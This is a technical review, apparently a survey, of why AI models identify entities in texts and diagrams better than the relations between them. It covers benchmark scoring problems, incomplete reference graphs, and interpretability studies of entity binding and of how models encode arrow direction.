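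In an average causal diagram from the academic papers, about 37 of the 600 possible arrows are true. Suppose a model classified all 600, accepting 90% of the true arrows and rejecting 95% of the false ones. It would find 33 true arrows but also add 28 false ones, for an F1 of 0.68. On a test with equal numbers of true and false arrows, the same model would have an F1 of 0.92.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same effect. When it had the correct variables, 42% of the arrows it drew were not in the published diagram. But an average diagram had only about 14 of these false arrows out of 563 possible ones, so the model correctly drew no arrow between more than 97% of the unconnected pairs.

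The share of possible arrows that are real also differs between tests, which makes their scores hard to compare. It is about 7% in the median causal diagram, but averages 17% for the web-style diagrams in *TopoAgent* and 23% for the network diagrams. A model that judged single arrows equally well in all three would score lowest on the causal diagrams.

*Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) measured how hard it is to pick out the related pairs. DocRED's Wikipedia passages have about 394 entity pairs each, and 97% of these have no relation in the reference. A model trained for the task scored 91.8 when it was given only the related pairs and had to name the relation, but 64.1 when it also had to decide which pairs were related.

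A false arrow can still mislead someone who uses the diagram, even if the model was very good at rejecting other false arrows. People face the same odds, but they can still do very well when the arrows are easy to see, such as when copying a published diagram.

### Relations missing from the reference graph

The 64.1 also reflects a fault in DocRED. Its annotators only accepted or rejected candidate relations, which came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from an early extraction model. The reference therefore leaves out any relation that was not among the candidates.

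One passage in DocRED names Max Martin and Shellback as the producers of Taylor Swift's song "I Knew You Were Trouble", but the dataset's labels list only Max Martin. A model that correctly named both would have Shellback marked wrong.

To make the corrected version, Re-DocRED, Tan and colleagues used three newer models to suggest more relations, had people check the suggestions, and added relations that followed logically. For example, if A was listed as B's sibling, they added that B was A's sibling. The average number of relations per test passage rose from 12.3 to 34.7, so almost two-thirds of the relations in Re-DocRED had been missing from the original.

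If a perfect reader listed all 34.7 relations, only 12.3 would match the original reference, for a precision of 0.35, a recall of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.52. The best trained models scored higher, probably because they had learned from the same incomplete labels which relations to leave out.

Four models scored between 13 and 15 points higher when trained and tested on the corrected labels. One of the four had not been used to suggest relations to add, so the gain didn't come only from adding what the tested models already predicted. The gap between naming a relation and finding it also fell, from 28 points to 14.

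Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of missing labels on Re-TACRED, a collection of single sentences. When they deleted 30% of the relations from the training and test data, F1 fell from 90.9 to 68.5. The score for naming the relation between entities known to be related fell only from 96.8 to 96.5.

Re-DocRED is probably still incomplete, because it includes only relations that a model suggested or a logical rule supplied. But missing labels can't explain why general-purpose language models do so badly on these passages, since GPT-4.1 did no better with the corrected labels.

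### Deciding what counts as a match

To compare two graphs, a program must first decide which nodes match. *TopoAgent* requires their names to be identical, apart from differences such as hyphens and underscores. If a diagram has three routers with the same label, the reference graph numbers them from left to right and top to bottom. A model could trace every line correctly and still lose credit for edges because it numbered the routers in a different order.

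*EmpiriGraph-Psy* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. The researchers had models turn 210 psychology abstracts into graphs of variables and their relations. Since two people might give the same variable different names, their scoring program ignores the names and pairs up the nodes in whatever way makes the most edges match.

This matching avoids penalizing synonyms, but it can also pair nodes that refer to different things. When Zhao and colleagues checked 100 of the paired nodes, 87 referred to the same variable. If the 13% that were wrong were spread evenly, about a quarter of the matched edges would have at least one wrong end, which would make the edge scores too high.

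Requiring the right type of relation can have little effect on the score. Zhao and colleagues' best system scored 0.72 when an edge needed the right type and direction, and 0.75 when it needed neither. On three kinds of computer-generated diagram with a legend, Guo and colleagues found that requiring the right type lowered GPT-5.6's score only from 84.4 to 84.0, but lowered the older Qwen3-VL-32B's from 58.1 to 49.8. The type matters more in class diagrams, where a model usually has to infer it. Most of the relationship errors Liang and colleagues counted were wrong types between the right classes.

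How lenient the scoring should be depends partly on how people will use the graph. Iga and Silaghi, in *Assessing LLMs Suitability for Knowledge Graph Construction*, scored models twice, once strictly and once with credit for any output that a program could still use after extra processing. The lenient score makes sense for a system that can clean up the output, but it would be misleading for one that can't.

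Lenient rules usually raise node scores as well as edge scores, so they don't necessarily close the gap. Saklad and colleagues' main scoring gives credit for anything the text supports. Under that scoring, Claude Opus 4.5's average precision and recall imply an F1 of about 0.72 on nodes and 0.45 on edges. Under the strict count, the model scored 0.59 and 0.30, so the gap is about the same.

### When a text has several valid graphs

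Two different graphs of the same text can both be right. One of the psychology abstracts first relates ethical leadership to employees' behaviour in general, then names two kinds of behaviour, unethical decisions and deviant acts. One reader might draw a single arrow to "employees' behaviour", while another might draw an arrow to each kind. If the reference contains only one of these versions, a reader who drew the other loses points on both nodes and edges.

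Zhao and colleagues included both broad and narrow variables in the reference graph and connected each broad variable to its narrower ones. When they compared the graphs using only the broad variables, their best system's score rose only from 0.72 to 0.73, so differences in the level of detail do not seem to explain many of its errors.

For the academic papers, Saklad and colleagues limited the problem by telling the models how many variables to use, but two diagrams with 25 variables can still differ in many ways. More than half of Claude Opus 4.5's arrows had some support in the text but did not match the published diagram, and many of these may have been reasonable choices. Adding missing relations to the reference would not entirely solve this, because a useful diagram has to leave out some true relations.

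### How well do people agree?

Comparing graphs made by different people shows how much annotators normally disagree. Three psychology students independently annotated 50 of Zhao and colleagues' abstracts. Using one student's graph as the reference for another's gave F1 scores of 0.72, 0.78 and 0.83 for the three pairs, an average of 0.77. The two doctoral students agreed most closely.

The best system, which used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 in five steps, scored 0.72 when every edge had equal weight and 0.74 when every abstract did. Both scores are within the students' range and slightly below their average. Trained people fell nearly as far short of perfect agreement, so the system's shortfall of more than a quarter doesn't mean it got that much of the task wrong.

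The comparison probably favors the system slightly. The students discussed their disagreements to produce the final reference, so each would likely agree with it more than with another student's first attempt. The result also depends on the five-step procedure, since GPT-5.4 scored only 0.53 with a single prompt, well below any pair of students.

Zhao and colleagues do not report how well the students agreed on the variables alone, so their study can't show whether people also find relations harder than entities. The few studies that report agreement on both suggest a small difference. The gap was about nine points on the scientific abstracts discussed earlier and almost zero in SciER when annotators started from scratch, while Gemini-2.5's gap on SciER was 41 points.

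When people copied drawn causal diagrams, the gap was about one point, and a single diagram accounted for 48 of the disagreements about arrows, almost half the total. GPT-5.6's gap on computer-generated diagrams was about 16 points. The diagrams were different, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between people and the model.

There is no similar figure for drawing a causal diagram from an academic paper. One economist drew a diagram for one of the papers, and a strict scoring program would have marked some of the economist's arrows wrong. Until several experts do the same task, it is hard to say whether Claude Opus 4.5's strict edge score of 0.30 is far below what a person would get.

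### What a fair test needs

A fair test would give the model the correct nodes, so that it could not lose several edges by missing one node. It would also need entity names that do not reveal the relations and a complete reference graph. People would have to take the same test to show how hard it is.

Questions about entities and relations should also be equally difficult apart from the relation itself, and Hou and colleagues' multiple-choice test comes fairly close to this. Both kinds of question had four options, and the arrows were random, so neither missing nodes nor an incomplete reference could lower the score. GPT-4o still got almost every entity question right but missed nearly a quarter of the questions about connected pairs. So scoring doesn't fully explain the gap in reading diagrams, at least for models from 2024.

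Even there, the relation question asked about two entities, while the entity question asked about one. A more closely matched test would ask the model which pair of entities appears in the diagram, then which pair is connected. Both questions would require the model to find two names, but only the second would require it to follow a line.

Schoenberg and colleagues' texts about made-up nouns meet several of these conditions, and recent models make very few errors on them. But the texts state every link, so they don't test whether a model can infer one. A harder version could describe the same invented systems less directly and leave some links unstated. People would need to take that version too, because a link that seems obvious to the text's writer may not be obvious to anyone else.

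## How do models keep track of which things belong together?

Language models attach something like a tag to each thing a text mentions, and things that belong together get matching tags. When researchers swap these tags inside a model, its answers change accordingly. But the tags largely encode the order in which things are mentioned, and they become less precise as the number of things grows. This may be one reason models name the right entities but connect them wrongly, though the studies below do not test that idea on graphs.

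### The binding problem

The binding problem is how to keep track of which features go together. Given a picture of a green square and a blue circle, a system that records only the features it finds would list green, blue, square and circle. It would make the same list for a blue square and a green circle, so it couldn't tell what color the square is.

Text raises the same problem, since "the doctor treated the nurse" and "the nurse treated the doctor" mention the same two people and the same action. A model that kept only a list of the people and the action would get both entities right but would have to guess who treated whom.

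Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, trace the problem to Frank Rosenblatt, who described a simple form of it in 1961. A conventional computer program binds a variable to a value by storing the value at a known address in memory, but a neural network has no such addresses built in. The problem later became part of a dispute over whether neural networks could explain human thought. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought needs structured symbols, which the networks of the time did not provide. In 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed that a network could bind two things by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, instead of adding the vectors. The sum green + square + blue + circle is the same for a picture of a green square and a blue circle as for a picture of a blue square and a green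 circle, but green × square + blue × circle is different from blue × square + green × circle. Greff and colleagues were still pessimistic about existing networks in 2020, arguing that training largely fixes the paths that information takes through a network, which makes it hard for the network to form new combinations.

### Matching tags

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) looked for binding in models' activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. One of their texts states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand. The model has to name Bob's city. It may have learned in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, but only the text links Bob to Thailand.

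They propose that the model does this in four steps:

1. It assigns each pair an abstract label, k, which is 0 for Alice and France and 1 for Bob and Thailand.
2. It stores each entity as the sum of two vectors, one for its content and one for its tag.
3. It stores each attribute, here the country, in the same way, with a tag that matches the entity's.
4. When a question mentions Bob, it finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

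In symbols, the activations for an entity e and an attribute a in pair k are roughly:

entity: f_E(e) + b_E(k)

attribute: f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms depend on the word, and the b terms are the tags, which depend only on the pair. Bob's tag, b_E(1), and Thailand's, b_A(1), can be different vectors as long as the model treats them as a match.

### Swapping the tags

If this account is right, swapping only the tags on France and Thailand should make the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris.

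Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two tags, because they could not observe a tag separately from its word. In each of 500 samples, they subtracted the activations of the first country from those of the second, then averaged the results. The differences between particular countries roughly cancel out, which leaves the difference between the tags. Adding this vector to the activations for France and subtracting it from those for Thailand swaps their tags.

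They ran the test on LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023. The table shows how often its answers matched the original text:

| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

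Swapping one set of tags almost always reversed the answers. Swapping both sets restored the original answers, because each person's tag matched the original country's again. The random vectors had almost no effect, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause the reversals. These results are strong evidence that the tags cause the model's answers.

The tags are also fairly general. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Tags from texts about colored shapes gave 71% accuracy, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and 33% for guessing. Tags from short biographies, where each attribute is several tokens long, gave only 47%. The model used a different mechanism, however, for one question-answering task.

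### Tags that follow the order of mention

*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that a tag mostly contains the order in which the text introduces things. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B texts about seven objects in seven boxes, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the boxes' activations varied most. Along one direction, the boxes' activations lined up in the order the text mentioned them.

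They then moved the first box's activation along that direction in steps. In one text, Box Z holds the coffee, and the next six boxes hold a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and meat. Asked what Box Z contains, the model answered "coffee" when the activation was unchanged, "stone" after one step and "map" after two. The third step gave "map" again instead of "coat", and the next three gave "string", "watch" and "meat". Each position in the order seems to occupy a range along the direction rather than a single point, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it.

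The direction encodes order rather than distance from the start of the text. When Dai and colleagues put filler words before the first box, every box appeared later in the text but the order stayed the same. The activations barely shifted along the direction, however long the filler was.

Dai and colleagues also rewrote the texts to mention an object and a box close together without putting the object in the box, as in a sentence that mentions an apple and then a box somewhere else. The order signals of the object and the box still matched almost as well as before. These signals can therefore show which things a text mentions together, but they contain little information about whether a relation connects them, let alone which relation.

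### Three ways to find the answer

Order works well as a tag when there are only a few pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* tested up to 20 and found that models combine it with two other methods. To separate the three, the paper used pairs of texts like these, in which each person loves one food or drink:

| Place in the text | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
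| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The model processes both texts. Just before it retrieves an answer to the first question, the researchers replace the activation at the last token with the one from the second text. The new answer depends on what that activation contains:

- Position: if it contains "second pair", the answer is jam, the second item in the first text.
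- Word identity: if it contains "the pair with Ann", the answer is ale.
- Direct pointer: if it contains a pointer to pie, the answer is pie.

All three methods appeared in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. With 20 groups of entities, position largely determined the answer when it pointed to a group near the beginning or end of the text, but explained only about 20% of the answers when it pointed to the middle. Many of the answers that none of the three methods predicted were close to the right position, as if the model had only an approximate position for the group.

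The paper describes this with a formula for the score of each candidate answer i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ²) + w_lex · [i = l] + w_ref · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups indicated by position, word identity and the direct pointer, and the w terms are weights. Each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 if not, so word identity and the pointer each support one candidate. N is a bell curve centered on p, so position also gives some support to neighboring groups. Its width, σ, is greatest for groups around the middle. When fitted to Gemma 2 2B, the formula produced answer probabilities with an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that used only position, and supported only group p, scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating every candidate as equally likely.

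As the number of groups rose from 3 to 20, position became less reliable for those in the middle, which explains why studies with two or three pairs had found it sufficient. The paper also increased the distance between groups by adding filler sentences, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. Word identity then had less influence, and position became almost useless for groups in the first half of the text, except the first one.

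The method a model can use also depends on the direction of the question. A language model processes text from left to right, so when it reaches "tea" it can store information about Tim there, but the activation for "Tim" can't contain information about "tea", which comes later. The model therefore relies more on a direct pointer back to Tim to answer "Who loves tea?" and more on word identity to answer "What does Tim love?"

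The experiment deliberately makes the three methods disagree, but in an ordinary text they all indicate the same answer, so the results don't show that models usually get such questions wrong. When *Mixing Mechanisms* made position agree with one of the other methods, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the answer they shared. A blurred position tag is a problem only if the other methods fail to make up for it.

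### Several relations and several roles

In these tests, it is clear from the words alone who does what. Ann can love ale, but not the other way round. The roles are also clear in the groups of three in *Mixing Mechanisms*, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument. In a causal diagram, however, both ends of an arrow are variables, and either could in principle influence the other. The same variable may also have several arrows.

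Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which each entity has several relations. One text gives two people's birthplaces and current homes:

| | Comes from | Lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Jose | Austin | Berlin |

In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, the activations for the cities formed a grid much like this table, with one direction for the person and another for the relation. To test whether the models use the grid, the researchers asked questions such as "If Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose?" To answer "Berlin", a model must take the relation from the example and the person from the question. When the researchers shifted the activation one place along the relation direction, the original answer's score fell and the score of the answer in the next cell rose. Shifts along the person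 direction had a similar effect.

So the tags can distinguish relations as well as entities, which the order signal alone could not. The grid also places similar relations close together. For example, "works as" and "serves as" are closer to each other than to "hates being". This might make similar relations easier to confuse, but the study didn't measure such errors.

Dai and colleagues also did not examine how a model tags something that changes role, from the attribute in one relation to the entity in the next. This case is essential for causal diagrams because every variable in a loop changes role this way. In the irrigation example from the beginning, yields are both the effect of irrigation and the cause of income. The texts were also synthetic, though the researchers varied the wording and tried 13 patterns of entities and relations.

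In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models represent who acts on whom, using sentences in which either person could do the action. They used three pairs (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and varied the grammar and word order so that the first person mentioned was not always the one who acted. They then used a linear probe to predict a person's role from the activations of Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. At the end of the sentence, the probe was right between 97.5% and 98.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

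Those results come from probes trained on the same pair of people they were tested on. When Dawlah and colleagues trained a probe on two of the pairs and tested it on the third, using the activation at the person's own token, accuracy was only 59% to 64%. The models may represent "the one who acts" somewhat differently for doctors and drivers. But two pairs may also be too few for a probe to learn a general signal, even if one exists.

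In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared how four models represent whole sentences. People judge two sentences as more alike if the same person does the action in both. For the models, how alike the representations were depended mostly on whether the sentences had similar grammar. Some attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, did track who did what to whom regardless of grammar. The information is therefore available in the models, but it affects their overall representations less than it affects people's judgments.

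### Does the architecture prevent binding?

Zhang (2025) argues in *Comprehension Without Competence* that models built like today's cannot bind reliably. A model learns one vector for each token, and that vector has to work in every context where the token appears. For instance, "9.11" may be a date, a software version or a number, so its vector is a kind of average of all three. According to Zhang, this keeps the model from treating the token as a symbol with a definite type. Zhang says relations suffer in the same way, because a model must assign "Alice" a role, such as sister or parent, before it can apply a rule about families.

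Zhang cites two kinds of failure as evidence. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also often failed to work out how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four sisters and one brother. The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister.

The celebrity questions test facts that a model learned in training, so they do not show whether it can bind things in a text it has just received. The puzzle does supply its facts in the text, but a model could connect Alice to her siblings correctly and still leave her out of the count. The models tested are also old by now, and Zhang's analysis excludes models that reason in writing or use tools.

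A more basic weakness of the averaging argument is that it concerns the vector a token starts with, while the tags Feng and Steinhardt found are in activations that the model computes separately for each text. An ambiguous starting vector doesn't prevent later layers from adding a precise tag.

There is also a direct counterexample in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on short programs with 16 assignments and a final question. If a program set k to 2, j to k and w to j, the question might be what w equals. To answer, the model had to follow up to four such steps and ignore the other assignments.

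The network Wu and colleagues studied had no built-in mechanism for following variable assignments in a program, and it learned to do so in three stages. At first it guessed numbers and got about 12% right. It then learned to take the answer from the first or second line, where it often appeared, and its accuracy rose to 56%. Finally it learned to follow the assignments, and its accuracy on new programs rose above 99.9%. By copying activations between programs, Wu and colleagues found that certain attention heads passed the value from one variable to the next along the chain, using the activations as a kind of memory with addresses.

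This network was trained only on tidy programs, but Feng and Steinhardt found their tags in general-purpose models, and swapping the tags had a more reliable effect in larger models. These findings are evidence against Zhang's objection to a similar study of a model trained only on school mathematics. Zhang predicts that such mechanisms would break down with ordinary, varied text.

General-purpose models can also bind accurately with more than two or three pairs. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 open models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun. The pairs were new each time, so the models couldn't rely on memory. Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% correctly. Most of the others made many more mistakes, and some were wrong more often than right.

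Even those mistakes don't always mean the binding was missing. When a model gave the wrong action, a linear probe could still find the right one in its activations about 32% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing at random among the eight actions. In a separate test with six pairs, Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the activations toward the action the probe had found, which raised the average accuracy of eight models by about 17 percentage points.

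These experiments refute the claim that transformers can't bind at all. They don't show that binding stays precise when a text has dozens of similar variables, each with a different role in each of several relations. Zhang could still be right that models are unreliable in such cases, but not because their architecture makes binding impossible.

### Could blurred tags scramble the relations?

If a model stores an entity as content plus a tag, the tag could become imprecise while the content stays clear. The model would then still name every entity but sometimes link one to the wrong entity, which would produce the good entity scores and poor relation scores seen in the rest of the evidence. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because these studies tested models with short questions about pairs or groups and did not require them to write out a graph.

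Suppose a model names all four variables in the irrigation text correctly but has an 80% chance of choosing the right partner for each arrow. Its node F1 would be 1.0, and its edge F1 would be about 0.8 if it drew the right number of arrows. If the errors were independent, it would get all three arrows in the loop right 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Feng and Steinhardt found part of this effect. When they moved the tags of two pairs close together, accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two answers. The model could distinguish the pairs again when the tags were far apart.

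If blurred tags cause errors in practice, the wrong partner should usually be a neighbor of the right one. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) provides some evidence of this from an experiment that disabled one of the signals CodeLlama-13B uses to track objects in boxes. In about 80% of the resulting errors, the model named an object one position away from the right one. But these errors came from deliberate damage to the model, so ordinary errors may follow a different pattern.

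Ordinary errors with images show a weaker version of the pattern. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about photos with three to six similar objects in a row, such as cars of different colors. Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the answer for another object in the row on 5.8% of the questions, and Qwen3-VL-Plus did so on 9.3%. In these cases the models recognized something that was in the picture but attached it to the wrong object.

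About 80% of these mix-ups involved an object next to the correct one, but about 60% of the possible mix-ups in this test were between neighbors, because most rows had only three objects. In a row of n objects, the average share is 2/n. About a quarter of the questions also asked about an object next to another one, such as the car to the right of the red car. A model that simply repeated "red" from the question would be counted as confusing two neighbors. Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to competition between neighboring objects, which fits the blur hypothesis, but part of it may come from the questions.

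Several results from earlier sections are harder to explain with blurred tags. The most common error in the scientific papers was a missing relation, but a blurred tag should produce a relation with the wrong partner. Claude Opus 4.5 did almost as well on the largest causal diagrams as on the smallest. Recent models reproduced up to 22 arrows between made-up nouns without a mistake.

Those texts may not test the tags much, however. Each sentence contains a complete relation, so a model can copy both ends of an arrow from the same sentence. Blurred tags would matter more when a relation spans several sentences, or when a word or phrase like "it" or "this practice" refers to something much earlier in the text.

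## Is the relation missing inside the model, or present and unused?

The relation can be missing or present and unused, sometimes at different stages of the same model. In small vision-language models, the image encoder captures the direction of an arrow between two nodes only faintly. The language model represents the direction more clearly once a question names the nodes, but it still answers at close to chance. In some text-only tests, researchers could find the right relation in a model's activations even when the model stated the wrong one.

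### Probes and interventions

A linear probe predicts a property of the input from h, the activations at one token or image patch:

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b holds one constant for each possible answer, and g turns the resulting scores into an answer. Researchers fit W and b to examples with known answers, leave the model unchanged, and test the probe on new examples. If the probe correctly predicts which way an arrow points, the activations contain information about its direction.

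The model may still not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, notes that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A complex probe may also compute a property itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) mentions this risk, which is one reason to keep probes simple.

A probe can fail to find information that is present in the model. Denning and colleagues found little information about who did what to whom in BERT's hidden units, even though some of its attention heads tracked it.

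To test whether a model uses information, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes, as Feng and Steinhardt did when they swapped binding tags. These tests and probes can give very different results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, changing the patches that showed objects affected the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count easily, but changing those patches had no effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found only a weak overlap between the features a probe relied on and those that affected the model's output.

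A common intervention removes the direction ŵ that the probe uses, by replacing h with h − (h·ŵ)ŵ. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that this doesn't test whether the model needs the information, since a new probe may still find it in other directions.

### Eleven questions about small diagrams

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Nodes Are Early, Edges Are Late*, used both methods on four open vision-language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They generated diagrams with five lettered nodes and no real-world subject, so the models could not rely on general knowledge. They first asked the models about eleven properties and listed the possible answers with each question. These are the percentages of correct answers:

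| Property | Chance | Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Gemma 3 4B | LLaVA 1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color of node A | 12.5 | 95.5 | 86.6 | 68.7 | 40.1 |
| Shape of node A | 20.0 | 78.4 | 72.6 | 51.8 | 31.3 |
| Number of arrows into A | 20.0 | 53.7 | 40.4 | 33.9 | 22.1 |
| Number of arrows out of A | 20.0 | 40.6 | 33.8 | 35.9 | 24.9 |
| Color of the edge between A and B | 12.5 | 80.6 | 61.0 | 53.2 | 33.2 |
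| Style of that edge (solid or dashed) | 50.0 | 85.7 | 73.3 | 67.0 | 47.3 |
| Whether an edge joins A and B | 50.0 | 81.2 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 54.4 |
| Direction of the edge | 50.0 | 53.9 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 50.0 |
| Whether a two-edge path leads from A to B | 50.0 | 55.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Number of nodes labeled A | 20.0 | 78.7 | 93.8 | 30.9 | 20.0 |
| Number of edges | 20.0 | 83.8 | 38.7 | 20.1 | 26.1 |

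Qwen3-VL 8B could usually identify whether an edge joined A and B and what color the edge was, but it could barely identify which way the edge pointed. Color is visible in any part of the line, while direction depends on the arrowhead and on which node is at each end.

The wording of the question may have lowered the direction scores. It asked for the direction of the edge "between node A and node B", with the options "forward" and "backward". Even a model that detected the arrowhead would have to interpret "forward" as from A to B to answer correctly. But the question about paths has no such ambiguity, and its scores were almost as low.

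Training data may also be a cause. Yoshida and colleagues searched the public data used to train LLaVA 1.5 and found that only 161 of 558,128 pre-training texts described an arrow's direction, as did 646 of 665,298 in the later instruction data.

### Where each property becomes readable

Yoshida and colleagues then trained probes on each layer of the image encoder and the language model. In early trials, some probes scored 100% by detecting the color in a patch, whether or not it belonged to node A. To prevent this, they added training diagrams that lacked the node or edge in question, for which the right answer was "none".

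The paper presents the probe accuracies as charts. For Qwen3-VL 8B, they show four patterns:

- Node properties become readable in the encoder, in patches on and around node A. When node A was in a different place, so were these patches.
- Counts become readable almost everywhere in the encoder's later layers, even in patches of blank background.
- Edge properties are weak in the encoder. In the language model, they become much clearer at the words in the question that name the nodes.
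- Paths remain hard to read throughout, with little improvement at those words.

The difference may arise because the encoder has an obvious place to store a node's color, in the patches that show it, but no single place to store a relation between two nodes. The encoder also processes the picture without the question, so it has no basis for singling out A and B from the ten possible pairs.

The other models showed broadly similar patterns, but the signals were weaker in Gemma and LLaVA. In LLaVA, background patches contained more readable information about node A than the patches that showed the node. Larger drawings and diagrams with seven nodes gave similar results for Qwen3-VL 8B.

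Yoshida and colleagues counted a probe as successful if it scored above chance, which is a low bar. For the image patches, they also reported the best position in each layer. With 200 test diagrams, a probe that guessed between two directions would reach 55% by luck about 9% of the time, and picking the best of many positions makes a lucky score more likely. The "none" option can only lower the probe's score, since it is always wrong on the test diagrams. Still, a score above chance shows only that there is some signal, not that it is strong enough to answer questions reliably. In the encoder, probes for most edge properties didn't score above chance.

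### Does the model use these signals?

To find out, Yoshida and colleagues took every patch where a probe had scored above chance and replaced its activations with the average of the remaining patches. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen patches.

The clearest figures are from an earlier version of the paper, in which Qwen3-VL 8B's starting scores were somewhat different. Changing the patches that the probes identified lowered the model's accuracy on the color of node A from 91.4% to 11.7%, while the control lowered it only to 83.4%. Accuracy on the color of the edge fell from 57.3% to 32.1%, and to 53.8% in the control. The model therefore relies on these patches. Changing them lowered accuracy on node color, node shape and edge color in all four models.

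Changing the patches had almost no effect on whether the model could tell that an edge joined A and B. The later version attributes results like this to the model already being near chance, with little accuracy to lose. That is true for direction and paths, so the intervention can't show anything about them. It isn't true for whether an edge existed, which Qwen3-VL 8B got right 81.2% of the time, so the model must have had that information in some form. The earlier version suggests that the form may be one a linear probe can't read. The intervention also changed only 3.5% of the patches, so the information may have been in the others.

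### Training only the language model

In the most informative test, Yoshida and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL 8B extra training on 4,900 questions about similar diagrams. In one version they trained only the language model, and in another they trained the encoder as well.

| Property | Before training | Language model trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of arrows into A | 53.7 | 71.1 | 63.8 |
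| Number of arrows out of A | 40.6 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Whether an edge joins A and B | 81.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| Direction of the edge | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Whether a two-edge path leads from A to B | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 |

Training only the language model raised the direction score from 53.9% to 70.8%. The encoder's output stayed the same, so the gain must come from better use of that output. Some of the gain may come from learning what "forward" means. The probes gave much the same results before and after training, and Yoshida and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the information was already there. They acknowledge that the probes could have missed a change.

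But 70.8% is still far from reliable. It is the score expected from working out the answer to 42% of the questions and guessing the rest. Either the encoder's signal is weak, or the training was too limited to make full use of it.

The number of arrows into or out of node A also depends on arrowheads, and those scores rose by 17 and 25 points. The encoder therefore probably passes on a fair amount of information about the arrowheads at a node. Matching an arrowhead to the node at the other end of its line may be harder.

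The path score improved by only 3 points. This is unsurprising because a model that gets each arrow right 71% of the time would get two arrows right about half the time. Training the encoder too raised the path score to 68.0%, but the same reasoning can't explain that rise, since accuracy on direction barely changed. The encoder may have learned something more specific about paths.

### Results on flowcharts

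Yoshida and colleagues repeated the probing on flowcharts with up to ten nodes, adapted from *FlowVQA*, and got a different result. Every property they tested, including direction and paths, was readable in Qwen3-VL 8B's image encoder. In the language model, direction and the existence of an edge were readable in the middle layers but not in the last ones, whereas on the five-node diagrams they had stayed readable through the last layers.

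The flowcharts had written labels, higher resolution and more conventional layouts, which may have made the edges easier to encode. The probe's task was also narrower, because the questions about edges always concerned the same two boxes, "Return True" and "End", and the tests for each edge property used variations of a single flowchart. Still, the results show that even a single model does not always encode edges late.

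### Absent, faint or unused?

A model may get a relation wrong because it never encodes the relation, encodes it too weakly to be reliable, or encodes it but does not use it. The properties in this study fit these explanations to different degrees.

Paths come closest to being absent from the model, because they were hard to read at every stage on the five-node diagrams and improved little without changes to the encoder. But a model doesn't need to store a path if it can work one out from the edges, and it can fail at that step even when it has read the edges correctly. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed four small models cards that each described one edge and its cost. The models read all 16,000 cards correctly when they saw them one at a time. Given 16 edges together, they found the lowest-cost three-edge path in only 13% to 43% of cases from images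 and 28% to 71% from text. The task also requires adding up costs, so the errors don't all come from connecting edges.

Direction is the best example of a relation that is only faintly represented in the encoder. Yoshida (2024) reported in a workshop poster that the image models CLIP and BLIP did not encode direction in a compact form. Terashita and colleagues' probe also performed at chance on the original CLIP.

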